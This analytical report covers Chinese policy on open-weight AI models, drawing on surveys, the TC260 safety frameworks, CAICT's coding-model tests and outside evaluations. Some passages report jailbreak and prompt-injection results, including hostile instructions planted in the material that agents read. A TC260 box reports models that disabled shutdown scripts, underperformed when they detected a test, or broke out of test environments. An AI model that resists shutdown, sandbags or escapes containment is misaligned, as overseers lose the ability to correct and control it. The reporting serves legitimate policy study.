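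Seventy per cent of respondents said they had joined an open-source AI community because they believed that AI should be open. Only 43 per cent said that the community's computing power and tools made models easier to use, and no more than 21 per cent chose any of the other three reasons. The report concludes that people take part more out of principle than for practical advantage. That may be so, but respondents could choose several reasons, so they had little incentive to leave out the one that reflects well on them.

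Respondents were less sure that openness makes AI safer. The questionnaire listed six possible benefits of open source, and these are the shares who said that it helped greatly with each:

| Benefit | Helps greatly |
|---|---|
| Faster innovation | 42% |
| Meeting varied needs | 41% |
| Shorter time from research to product | 40% |
| Wider use of AI products | 38% |
| Lower costs | 34% |
| Greater safety | 28% |

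Safety also came last, at 61 per cent, when the drafters included people who said that openness "sometimes" helped. Each of the other benefits was above 70 per cent.

Asked why they would choose an open model, 56 per cent of respondents cited lower cost and just under half cited easier deployment. The most common reason for choosing a closed model was better control of security risks, cited by 43 per cent, while 32 per cent gave this as a reason for choosing an open one. Better performance was cited by 27 per cent as a reason for choosing a closed model and by 12 per cent for an open one.

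These answers are weaker evidence of views on public danger than they seem, because the question used the word anquan and referred to risks in "the system". A bank's programmer might choose an open model because customers' records stay on the bank's computers, and another might choose a closed one because the provider repairs its flaws. Both would be thinking of their own system's security, so neither answer would show whether the programmer expects open models to help criminals.

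The English edition contradicts itself on the largest obstacle to adopting open-source AI. The text names insufficient openness, at 36 per cent, but the chart puts unknown security risks at 37 per cent. The Chinese text says only that the share choosing insufficient openness was "relatively high". The one-point gap is about eleven people, too few to show which obstacle worries the community more. But the English text ranks the answer that calls for more openness above the one that calls for caution.

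Less common obstacles included fears that open models would not receive long-term support (26 per cent), compliance problems (23 per cent), shortages of skilled people (18 per cent), weaker performance (17 per cent) and a lack of suitable computing power (16 per cent). One per cent saw no obvious obstacle.

Respondents were optimistic about the rewards of open source, though many had not yet seen any. Fifteen per cent reported major gains from what they had put into it and 34 per cent slight ones. Another 31 per cent had gained almost nothing but expected gains soon, while 20 per cent expected none for a long time. More than 60 per cent agreed with each of six predictions, including that open-source AI would become safer. About 65 per cent expected growing regulatory pressure.

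The respondents were self-selected users of an open-model platform, and they made up about one in 14,000 of ModelScope's developers at the time. People who avoid open models because they think them dangerous are unlikely to have seen the survey, so the 70 per cent figure cannot be taken as an estimate of what Chinese developers in general believe. The doubts about safety are more informative, because this group had reason to think well of open models and a broader sample would probably have expressed more doubt. These doubts are still opinions, though, and most application developers have no special knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks.

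### Safety as a public good, and models as one

The report credits Chinese developers with helping to create "global public goods". *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) explains that a public good is open to everyone (non-excludable) and that one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others (non-rivalrous). A stable climate is a standard example. An open-weight model fits this definition well once its developer publishes it.

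A footnote to this phrase cites a report the drafters' team released at the 2024 World AI Conference, but that report was about AI safety as a global public good, not about models. Blomquist and colleagues list Jia and Zhao, two of their co-authors, among the 2024 report's authors. In their summary, the report treated the ability to govern AI as the good that countries should share. One country can adopt another's safety rules and learn from its mistakes without depriving it of anything, as already happens in aviation and nuclear power. The report covered reliability and fairness as well as safety, a broader approach than that of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The Dialogues' Venice statement of September 2024 concentrated on technical safeguards against catastrophe.

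The change from safety to models matters because the case for public support is much weaker for models. A company that tests its models thoroughly pays the whole cost, while its competitors and the public share the benefit. Blomquist and colleagues point out that companies and countries are therefore tempted to leave safety work to others, and the world gets too little of it. This is an argument for public funding or binding rules. Companies already have commercial reasons to publish models, so open models may need no such help. Calling both safety and models public goods makes it easy to overlook this difference.

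Open models and safety from them also depend on different people. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish between "single best-shot" goods, for which one great success is enough, and "weakest link" goods, for which everyone's protection is limited by the most careless participant. Open models resemble the first kind, since one generous lab can supply the whole world, while safety from them is closer to the second. If nine labs hold back a dangerous model and the tenth publishes one like it, the public is exposed. In the earlier example, the harm to outsiders might therefore be nearly as large when only one lab released its model. Cooperation to restrain release has to include almost everyone, which makes it much harder to achieve than the cooperation the drafters describe.

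By July 2025 the language of public goods also had official approval. Premier Li Qiang said in the conference's opening speech that AI should be an international public good, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event. The term was still under discussion a year later, when CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua, published *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), which considers how far open models deserve to be called public goods.

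### The five-point agenda

The drafters end with an agenda for "responsible open-source AI". Its five points are:

1. Study and promote open-source AI, and build public support for it.
2. Reform its governance in line with the way the technology and the industry develop.
3. Take its safety risks seriously, and make safety part of the open-source spirit.
4. Extend it to more industries, and train people who understand both AI and their own field.
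5. Create institutions that reward cooperation.

The agenda's entire safety policy is in its third point. The drafters want people to treat AI safety as a public good, develop self-governance, involve society at large and close gaps in the ability to manage risks. They also mention that open releases of frontier models are changing the conditions for safety work. But the point requires nothing of any particular person or organisation. It sets no test, no level of danger that should delay a release and no penalty, so a developer who published a powerful model without testing it would not clearly have violated the policy.

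It also recommends governing AI "in application", or dealing with problems as people use the technology. This suits closed models better than open-weight ones, which need most of their checks before release, and the agenda has no specific proposals for that stage. It credits the Chinese community with ethics initiatives, codes of conduct, content checks and independent safety tests, but gives no results from any of them and doesn't name any kind of misuse. According to Concordia AI, the head of CAICT warned at the conference itself that people could misuse advanced AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

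In March 2025, Blomquist and colleagues warned that the leading developers may feel less responsible for safety if it becomes everyone's responsibility. Jia and Zhao were among the co-authors, though according to the paper, co-authors need not agree with every point. The agenda Jia and Zhao helped write four months later has this weakness, since it addresses "stakeholders" in general and assigns no duty to the companies that train the models.

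The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the conference organisers released that week, was somewhat more specific. It called for a compliance system for open source, technical safety guidelines for open-source communities and ways to trace misuse. Once the guidelines were written, a developer could be found to have broken them. But the plan too had little force, because, as Concordia AI notes, no government body had publicly taken on the task of carrying it out.

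In the drafters' own survey, more respondents named unknown security risks as an obstacle than named compliance problems. The drafters suggest that the community may fear uncertain dangers more than the risk of breaking clear rules. If they are right, many of the developers they surveyed would have accepted clearer rules than the agenda offers.

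## What Chinese safety frameworks and tests say about open weights, 2024 to 2026

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the closest thing China has to an official list of AI dangers. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, first published it in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. Each version identifies open models as a source of danger more explicitly than the last. Over the same period, CAICT, Concordia AI and several foreign organisations tested how open models behave, and most of them found weak safeguards. Few of them said which models developers should withhold.

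### Three versions of one framework

The framework is guidance that companies are not legally required to follow. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has not rushed to issue new binding rules since its rules on generative AI, and keeps its influence partly through TC260's yearly updates. Companies can learn from each version what worries the regulator.

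TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) treats open source mainly as a way to make supply chains more varied and harder to cut, and it encourages developers to share AI technology on open-source terms. It warns that a flaw in a foundation model passes to the products other companies build by fine-tuning it, but this warning covers foundation models in general. The framework also includes what Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, calls frontier risks, meaning dangers from the most capable systems. One is that a future AI might gather resources, copy itself and try to take control from people, though the framework does not connect this danger with the publication of weights.

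Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek's R1. It kept the structure of the first version, but SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that it divided risks more finely and added principles for grading them. TC260 now applied its general warnings to open models, saying that defects in an open foundation model could spread to whatever people built on it and that criminals could more easily train malicious models of their own. Sheehan and Singer read this passage as a sign of growing official concern. Preventing loss of control also became one of the framework's governing principles.

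The third version appeared on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the drafters included the regulator's data and technology centre, research institutes and companies. An entry on unreliable safety mechanisms in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) compares open and closed models. It says that the maker of a closed model designs the safeguards alone, so the rules are opaque, outsiders can hardly audit them and users cannot adjust them. It also says that the safeguards of open models "may be removed, weakened or bypassed", and that nobody can update or repair every copy.

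Both descriptions are accurate, but a closed model's faults are easier to fix. A company can fix much of what is wrong with a closed model by letting auditors in or giving customers more settings. Once it releases an open model, it cannot fix that model's faults, which may harm people who have never used it. TC260 lists both sets of faults without weighing them, so a developer deciding whether to publish learns the risks of each option but gets little help choosing between them.

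The new version warns that attackers can now carry out complex cyberattacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and might build and spread autonomous attack tools. A box on loss of control describes models that reportedly changed or disabled a script meant to shut them down, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface also warns of AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee. TC260 does not distinguish between open and closed models when it reports these behaviours, although a developer can suspend only a closed model.

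The same chapter also contains an argument in favour of open weights. One of the AI risks it lists is that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off access to chips, software, tools and services. Open weights would help with the software and services, but not with the chips.

TC260's criteria for grading risk include how intelligent a system is, and where and how widely people use it. These criteria suit a finished service, such as a hospital's diagnostic tool. But the publisher of an open model knows only the model's capability, because other people will choose the uses later and need not tell anyone. The publisher could grade the model for its worst plausible use, which would restrict many models, or leave the grading to each user, which would do nothing about users with bad intentions.

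### CAICT on misuse and KawaiiGPT

CAICT, the industry ministry's institute, is blunter about open source. Its *人工智能安全治理研究报告 (2025年)*, a report on AI safety governance published in January 2026, says open release has significantly lowered the barrier to obtaining and using AI, which invites abuse. It adds that harm from an open model usually passes through a long chain of developers, adapters and users, so simple back-end protections, such as filters on a provider's servers, are hard to apply.

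A slide edition of the report, which ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* describes, cites KawaiiGPT, a chatbot for people who want help that ordinary chatbots refuse. According to the slides, KawaiiGPT and other black-market tools spread on the code-sharing site GitHub in September 2025, and a user could install them on a Linux computer in under five minutes.

The KawaiiGPT example shows that such tools are easy to get, which is a real problem, but it is weak evidence about open weights. A program that installs in five minutes is probably a light tool that passes requests to a model running elsewhere, and its developers could have posted it on GitHub even if no company had released a model's weights. ChinAI quotes an analysis that found KawaiiGPT and a similar tool, WormGPT 4, "technically underwhelming", though of some help to low-level hackers. To show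 that open weights add to the danger, CAICT would have needed a case in which someone altered a downloaded model and used it to do harm they could not have done otherwise.

Its other example is Ollama, a program for running downloaded models. When people used Ollama to run DeepSeek privately, the default settings left a network port open without a login, so strangers could reach the model, extract information, feed it falsehoods or overload it. In this case the fault harms the person running the model, who can fix it by changing the settings.

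CAICT also argues that companies building products on other people's models know too little about the underlying data, framework and parameters, and can only add guardrails or a knowledge base afterwards, which cannot remove dangers inside the model. This is too pessimistic about open weights. CAICT's own report recommends further training on a small, carefully chosen set of safety questions and answers as a cheap way to make a model safer. A company that holds the weights can do this itself, while a customer who rents a closed model usually depends on what the provider allows, though neither can inspect the training data.

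Elsewhere in the report, CAICT advises organisations in finance, medicine and education to prefer running models on their own premises, which open weights make easy and cheap. Nobody else can then see what happens on the machine. CAICT recommends this property to banks but worries about it when criminals have a model. The two positions are consistent, but a policy on releasing weights would have to compare the two effects, and the report does not.

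### Fifteen coding models

CAICT's own tests are better evidence than its examples. In November 2025 it published assessments of 15 open-source models that write computer code, made by Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. As AI Safety in China reports, the testers looked both for faulty code and for willingness to help attackers, and placed each model in one of four classes:

| CAICT's rating | Models |
|---|---|
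| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

The riskiest kind of task is having the model write a program from a description in words. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could have done real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40 per cent of requests that testers disguised with more advanced methods. They resisted 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

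These results are more credible because they run against the interests of CAICT's parent ministry. They probably understate the help a determined attacker could get, because the testers left the models' refusals in place. But CAICT reported no results on the same tasks for closed models or for people using a search engine, so the figures show how much harm the models could assist, but not their marginal risk.

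Working attack code is also only one step in an attack. PACEbench, a set of tests by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, put seven leading models into simulated networks with several computers and real defences. The models exploited some simple, single weaknesses, did much worse in complex networks and never got past a working web application firewall. The researchers concluded in 2025 that the models did not yet pose a significant threat in practice. By September 2026, however, TC260 was describing repeated tests in which advanced models completed multi-step attack simulations on their own.

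The report that accompanied the coding tests ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT gave loss of control through artificial general intelligence a medium-to-low priority because the harm would be very great but seemed unlikely soon. The report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, although CAICT's president had warned of it the previous July. A model can do well on Chinese tests and still be dangerous to publish because, according to CAICT, these tests concentrate on compliance with domestic law, policy and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious intent.

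Even CAICT's regular safety benchmark has varied in what it covers. According to ChinAI, the first edition, in April 2024, covered risks such as power-seeking, but the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods. CAICT has since announced a wider version with a category for frontier risks. It invited companies to register for its first assessments of 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to take part.

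### The World Internet Conference report

Also in November 2025, a committee of the World Internet Conference, an annual event organised by the internet regulator, published a plan for governing AI through the United Nations. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who also leads an AI safety institute in Beijing, directed the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The plan, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), drew on about 40 experts, including Zhang Linghan of the Scholars' Draft and staff of Alibaba Cloud and CAICT.

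They approach openness by criticizing restrictions on technology. They write that some countries seek an advantage through export controls and blockades, but that these measures have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. This is at least arguable as a criticism of American chip controls, but it does not carry over to model weights. The spread of AI despite chip controls does not show that withholding a dangerous model would achieve nothing, because a model spreads much faster once its developer has published it.

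The report gives extreme dangers more weight than CAICT did in the same month. It discusses the misuse of AI in weapons, loss of control over systems approaching superintelligence, and threats to "human survival". AI Safety in China lists the report's proposals, which include shared testing tools, early warnings across borders, and emergency protocols that would let governments suspend risky experiments and halt a model's deployment.

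A protocol of that kind would work on a closed model but not on private copies of an open one. That autumn, Zhou Hui, who led the work on the Model Law, made a proposal with the same limitation. He argued that the State Council should have legal power to suspend the development or deployment of extremely dangerous AI. This power could prevent the release of an open model but not undo it, so officials would need to know of the danger before release.

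### How Concordia AI scores models

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025 to track changes in risk over time. It covers models from 15 leading developers in four domains: cyberattack, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. In each domain, some benchmarks measure capability, such as skill at difficult laboratory or hacking problems, while others measure safety, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to trick it. For loss of control, where there may be no harmful request to refuse, the safety benchmarks measure traits such as honesty. The platform combines the capability and safety scores into a Risk Index, which rises with capability and falls as safeguards improve.

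A simplified version shows what this means for open weights. The risk is R = C × (1 − S), where C is a model's capability and S is the strength of its safeguards, each between 0 and 1. The formula and numbers are illustrations, not Concordia AI's own.

| Model | C | S | R as released | R without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
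| Open, with better safeguards | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.70 |

As released, the improved open model looks the safest of the three. But retraining it to stop refusing brings S close to 0 and raises the risk to 0.70, the same as for the open model with weaker safeguards. The last figure for the closed model is higher still, but outsiders cannot retrain that model and have to look for tricks the provider has not yet blocked. An index based on models as released therefore reflects fairly well what careless or mildly malicious users can do, but it is a poor measure of the danger from a skilled attacker who has the weights.

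Concordia AI presented the first results in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which reported record risk levels in all four domains. Over a year, the highest index reached by any model rose by 31 per cent for cyberattack, 38 per cent for biological risk, 17 per cent for chemical risk and 50 per cent for loss of control. These figures track the highest index to date, so they can never fall, and they describe the most dangerous models rather than the average one.

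OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models, which are closed, stayed at low risk. For models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, all Chinese developers that publish weights, risk spiked early and then fell in areas such as cyberattack. Across all the models, however, Concordia AI found open-weight and proprietary ones broadly similar in capability and safety. The developer's safety work seems to have mattered more than whether the weights were released, at least for models with their safeguards still in place.

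Concordia AI reported on 29 May 2026 that, by the first quarter of the year, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The improvement helps open models less, since people who want to misuse one can remove the safeguards. The stagnation affects open and closed models alike. Users who fear that a model will deceive them don't want to remove its honesty, so its safety training would mostly survive the download, though ordinary fine-tuning might still weaken it by accident. Work on loss of control is therefore one of the few kinds of safety work whose benefits a developer can publish along with the weights.

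The 12 August update was more alarming, with risk indices up severalfold and several models past a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, so some of the rise could come from changes in the tests, but the rise fits what TC260 wrote about cyberattacks a month after the update.

### What testers found in DeepSeek and GLM models

DeepSeek published its own assessment of R1 in Nature in September 2025, in the same week as the second version of TC260's framework. DeepSeek judged the model's built-in safety to be moderate, about level with a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Safety was much better with the risk control system that DeepSeek runs around the model in its own service. DeepSeek also acknowledged that R1 could be jailbroken (tricked by prompts into answering what it should refuse), that its reasoning ability made dangerous plans more workable,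 and that further fine-tuning could damage a public model's protections.

People who run R1 on their own machines do not get that system, so the moderate safety rating applies to them. For anyone who retrains the model to stop refusing, that rating is an upper limit.

Two weeks later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the American standards institute NIST, published a less favourable comparison. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, a May 2025 update of R1, and V3.1) against four American ones on 19 benchmarks of performance, cost, security and political bias. When the testers used a common jailbreaking method, the updated R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. They also ran the models as agents, which carry out tasks such as handling email, and planted hostile instructions in the material the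 agents read. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as the American ones.

The jailbreaking result drew more attention, but the result on agents is more relevant to ordinary use of open weights. A serious criminal who has downloaded R1 can retrain it and does not need a jailbreak to endanger the public. A small company that runs R1 to sort its email will use the model as it is, and an outsider could turn it against the company.

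The American centre is part of the Commerce Department, which wants American AI to sell abroad, so its choice of comparisons warrants some caution. One of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so the evaluation did not simply compare open models with closed ones. Its results are better evidence about how DeepSeek trained its models than about the effects of releasing open weights.

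A test of a newer Chinese model shows that the problem continued after 2025. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2, and The Next Web reported the results in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In hacking and biology, the model trailed two leading closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, by a few months. It refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark with it, so the estimate of the gap in hacking ability must rest mainly on GPT-5.5.

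This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that safeguards against misuse were improving, unless most of the improvement came from other developers. It is also awkward for Z.AI, which helped Concordia AI write a risk framework for open-weight models but published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. The debate about how easily attackers can strip safeguards hardly matters for a model that refuses nothing as released.

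Closed models have failed too. The research group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies can at least block each method once they learn of it. Refusals also hinder defenders, who often need the same knowledge as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach, and its head, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a criminal gang can.

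In December 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on a comparison of how leading models behave as autonomous agents, in which open-weight models did worst. Publishing a model does not make it behave badly, and a likelier cause is that some developers of open models spend less on safety. The result still matters for Concordia AI's decision to leave loss of control out of its open-weight framework for lack of evidence. Nobody can recall or correct every copy of an open-weight model, so if these models are also the worst-behaved agents, openness makes the consequences worse even when it did not cause the behaviour.

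### From findings to decisions about release

Papadatos concludes most plainly that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The Chinese texts of 2024 and 2025 make no similar recommendation. CAICT rated two open coding models as high risk but did not say that their developers should have kept them private. Its governance report describes approvingly OpenAI's policy of deploying only models rated at medium risk or below, but does not propose a rule linking test results to release for open models. The safety commitments that CAICT promotes, which 22 companies had signed by the time of the report, cover risk management, testing and transparency in general terms.

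Institutional interests explain part of this. CAICT's ministry supports open source, and Alibaba, which publishes many of the models, helped with the governance report. Justifying a decision to withhold a model is also technically difficult. A tester would have to measure the model with its safeguards removed, compare it with what people can already download, and decide how much added danger is too much. CAICT's coding tests did none of this. Concordia AI's index does not measure models with their safeguards removed, although the organisation addressed release directly in a September 2026 analysis.

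The timing of testing matters as much as the method. CAICT tested coding models that were already public, and DeepSeek published its paper on R1 eight months after releasing the weights. Results that come after a release can help users choose a model and help developers train the next one. Testers can affect the release itself only if they have access to the model while its developer can still decide to withhold it.

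## Open models as access for developing countries: the reports of April 2026

When a developer withholds a dangerous model, clinics and schools in countries that could not have trained one themselves also go without it. In April 2026 the World Internet Conference published two think-tank reports that argue for open models largely on behalf of people who cannot afford the alternatives. The report by ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing platform, discusses small developers and neglected users, while the one by researchers in Zhejiang province discusses the gap between rich and poor countries. Both present free weights as a way for these people to get AI, but neither works out what a large model needs to run.

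### ModelScope's flywheel

In *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that open release sets off a "flywheel effect", in which each round of use makes the next one easier. A company publishes a model's weights along with tools and methods. A small team can then skip the training, which might have cost tens of millions of dollars, and build a product in days instead of months. Since a failed attempt now wastes little time or money, people who are not programmers try ideas that large companies would have rejected for lack of customers. Those who succeed find work or income and share what they have made, which draws more developers to the same models.

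The report's other slogan, "born global", concerns exports. Chinese developers used to translate and adapt foreign applications for the Chinese market. Dai and colleagues say that these developers now build for the whole world and export both applications and technology. They call Qwen a "de facto standard" for the global industry and say that Chinese developers also want to help set safety standards. Legal writers that spring were calling this ambition "using technology to carry rules".

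The main evidence is a survey of ModelScope's own users. The platform approached more than 200,000 of them and kept about 10,250 responses. Some of the results are weaker than the report's text suggests. According to the report, 53 per cent of respondents secured "real job opportunities" through open source, but the questionnaire in the appendix defines that answer as an invitation to an interview. The report also says that 96 per cent are ready to share what they build, but only 46 per cent were "very willing". Another 36 per cent would share as long as they gave away no trade secrets, and 15 per cent wanted something in return, such as computing time. The questionnaire had no question about where respondents lived, so the survey cannot show what open models do for poor countries.

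The case studies are more persuasive. A designer without a computer science degree built glasses that guide blind people along pavements, at a manufacturing cost of 100 yuan (about $14). A visually impaired developer trained a small model to recognise traffic lights and paid gig workers 200 yuan to label 3,390 pictures. Open tools clearly helped both of them, but so did free computing time from ModelScope, cheap Chinese components and an online marketplace for hiring gig workers. A developer in a country without these things could download the same files but would find it much harder to make the glasses.

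One chapter, five of the report's 34 pages, covers safety and calls open source the "optimal approach" to it. It mainly argues that thousands of outsiders find faults one company would miss. One of its examples is an exposed DeepSeek database containing sensitive information, which the security company Wiz found soon after R1's release. This example does not fit, because the fault was in DeepSeek's own systems and Wiz could have found it just as easily if the weights had been private. OpenClaw, an open-source program for AI agents, is a better example. After it spread, users reported deleted data, hijacked machines and malicious plug-ins, and its developers responded with several rounds of fixes. But OpenClaw is ordinary software, which is far easier to repair than a model's weights, and some users discovered its faults only when they lost data.

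The chapter covers attacks on people who use models but omits the use of models to attack others, a danger TC260 and CAICT had both already described. Its argument also depends on many developers working on safety, but in ModelScope's survey 7 per cent said they built safety tools, compared with 47 per cent who built productivity tools.

### The "impossible trinity"

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Research on the Evolutionary Dynamics of the Global AI Divide*, start from what poor countries lack. Earlier digital divides concerned internet access and the skills to use it, but they argue that the AI divide also depends on computing power, data, skilled people and a say in the rules. Africa has roughly 1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity. Even companies that adopt AI often gain little from it. Nearly 40 per cent of companies are trying out generative AI, but fewer than 5 per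 cent of the projects run stably and bring substantial returns.

The report blames an "impossible trinity" of technology, capital and politics for poorer countries falling behind in AI. Only companies with a great deal of capital can afford to train advanced models; the report cites an estimate of $78 million in computing costs for OpenAI's GPT-4. To recover the money, these companies keep their models closed and charge for access. Governments that regard AI as a source of power then protect their leading companies and restrict chip exports, which puts poorer countries further behind.

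The name comes from economics, where it refers to three goals of which a government can achieve only two: a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and an independent monetary policy. Technology, capital and politics are not related in that way, and Fang and colleagues never show that a country could have two of them by giving up the third. They describe a vicious circle, and that name would suit their remedy better, because breaking a circle at one point may be enough.

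The remedy is the "DeepSeek pathway". Efficient design makes training cheaper, open weights remove the fee for access, and local teams adapt the model to their own language and needs, so a country moves from receiving technology to mastering it. But cheaper training mainly helps whoever trains the model. A health ministry that downloads R1 never had to pay for training, and it still needs chips, electricity and engineers.

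Fang and colleagues partly accept this. They recommend regional centres with shared computing time, clean power, broadband and data centres of a size each country can sustain. They write that the real bottleneck for most developing countries is often "whether there is organizational capacity to turn models into services." This is the report's most useful observation, and it weakens the report's claim that technological innovation is the "fundamental engine" for closing the divide.

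The reports devote one paragraph to the safety of open models. It recommends basic tests, reviews for bias, labels on data sources and ways to trace responsibility, so that low barriers do not lead to "high-risk diffusion". It does not specify who would run the tests or what result should stop a release. Another passage recommends human review and impact assessments where AI helps to decide on welfare, credit or medical priority. Those measures would protect people from careless use of AI by banks and ministries, whether the model was open or closed.

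Both reports use a version of the same slogan. Dai and colleagues call stagnation "the greatest insecurity", and Fang and colleagues say the same of the failure to develop. The Chinese word behind "insecurity" is presumably a negative form of anquan, which means both safety and security, so the slogan implies that development is a kind of safety. A country short of doctors may have more to fear from going without AI than from using it badly. But criminals can also use a published model against that country, which probably has fewer people and less money to defend itself than a richer country does.

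### What the adoption figures measure

Supporters of open release often point to how fast Chinese models have spread. Published estimates of their share range from 6 to 41 per cent, because they measure different things at different times.

The highest figure is for downloads. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from its site over the previous year, more than those of any other country. According to The Decoder, the American share was over 60 per cent at the end of 2022. Lambert and Brand (2026), who follow about 1,500 leading models, found that China overtook the United States in the summer of 2025. But downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model, since automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, and a worse measure of use in poor countries. Hugging Face found that models are typically used most in the region that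 made them, so much of the demand for Chinese models may come from China.

Download totals are even harder to compare. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported more downloads than that in six months for Alibaba's models alone. Downloads may have grown very quickly, but the two totals were probably also counted differently.

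Derivatives, the altered versions of a model published by others, show where developers are putting in work. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or over 200,000 counting every model tagged Qwen. By August it counted 151,448, according to a report quoted by Constellation Research, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. A derivative may be a serious adaptation to a neglected language or a compressed copy that hardly anyone uses. About half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads.

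OpenRouter's figures count tokens instead. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, cite an OpenRouter study in which the share of Chinese open models rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in late 2025. Dai and colleagues report that Chinese models processed 5.16 trillion tokens in the week of 16 to 22 February 2026, while American ones processed fewer than 3 trillion, and describe this as developers around the world voting with their feet. But a programmer whose AI agent works all night may use more tokens than a whole school, so the totals give heavy users much more weight. They also do not show which countries the tokens came from.

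Only one of these measures separates poor countries from rich ones. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, estimates visits to the websites of AI services from 135 countries. Chinese services' share of visits rose from 3 per cent to 13 per cent in the two months after R1 appeared, then fell to about 6 per cent by August 2025. Their share across 2025 was above 20 per cent in 11 countries. In Yemen, it rose from 5.1 per cent before R1 to 35.3 per cent after it.

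Wang and Siler-Evans also compared each country's share with its income per person. They found no relationship before R1, but afterwards poorer countries tended to use Chinese services more, with a correlation of −0.25. The correlation remained significant after they controlled for each country's earlier share and its political system. This is evidence of demand in poorer countries, but it accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation between countries. Wang and Siler-Evans also did not control for whether American services were available in each country.

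More importantly, these visits were to services that Chinese companies run on their own servers. The study leaves out phone apps, APIs and copies of models on private machines. Someone in Yemen could have typed a question into DeepSeek's website even if DeepSeek had kept R1's weights private. Open release probably helped make DeepSeek famous, but these users were using a free website, which closed American models also have.

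National projects come closer to showing how governments use model weights. Dai and colleagues list Singapore's choice of Qwen for a Southeast Asian language model, a national reasoning model in the United Arab Emirates, and AI agents for South Korean telecoms companies. All three are rich countries with their own engineers and data centres, though Singapore's model could help its poorer neighbours because it covers their languages.

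Malaysia, a middle-income country, announced a "sovereign" AI system in 2025 that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), the government withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. No one could take the model's weights away from Malaysia, but it still depended on a supplier for the chips.

### The memory Kimi K3 needs

To answer questions at a useful speed, a computer normally has to hold all of a model's weights in the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. The weights of a model with N parameters, each stored in b bits, take up N × b ÷ 8 bytes. Engineers often use 8 or 4 bits for each parameter instead of 16, which saves memory but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

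Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each they fill 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes. A large accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 17.5 of them, which in practice means 18. At 8 bits they take up twice as much memory, or 35 accelerators. Smaller models need far less:

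| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Memory at 8 bits | 80 GB accelerators (4 bits / 8 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 2,800 GB | 18 / 35 |
| DeepSeek V3 or R1 | 671 billion | 336 GB | 671 GB | 5 / 9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 16 GB | 32 GB | 1 / 1 |
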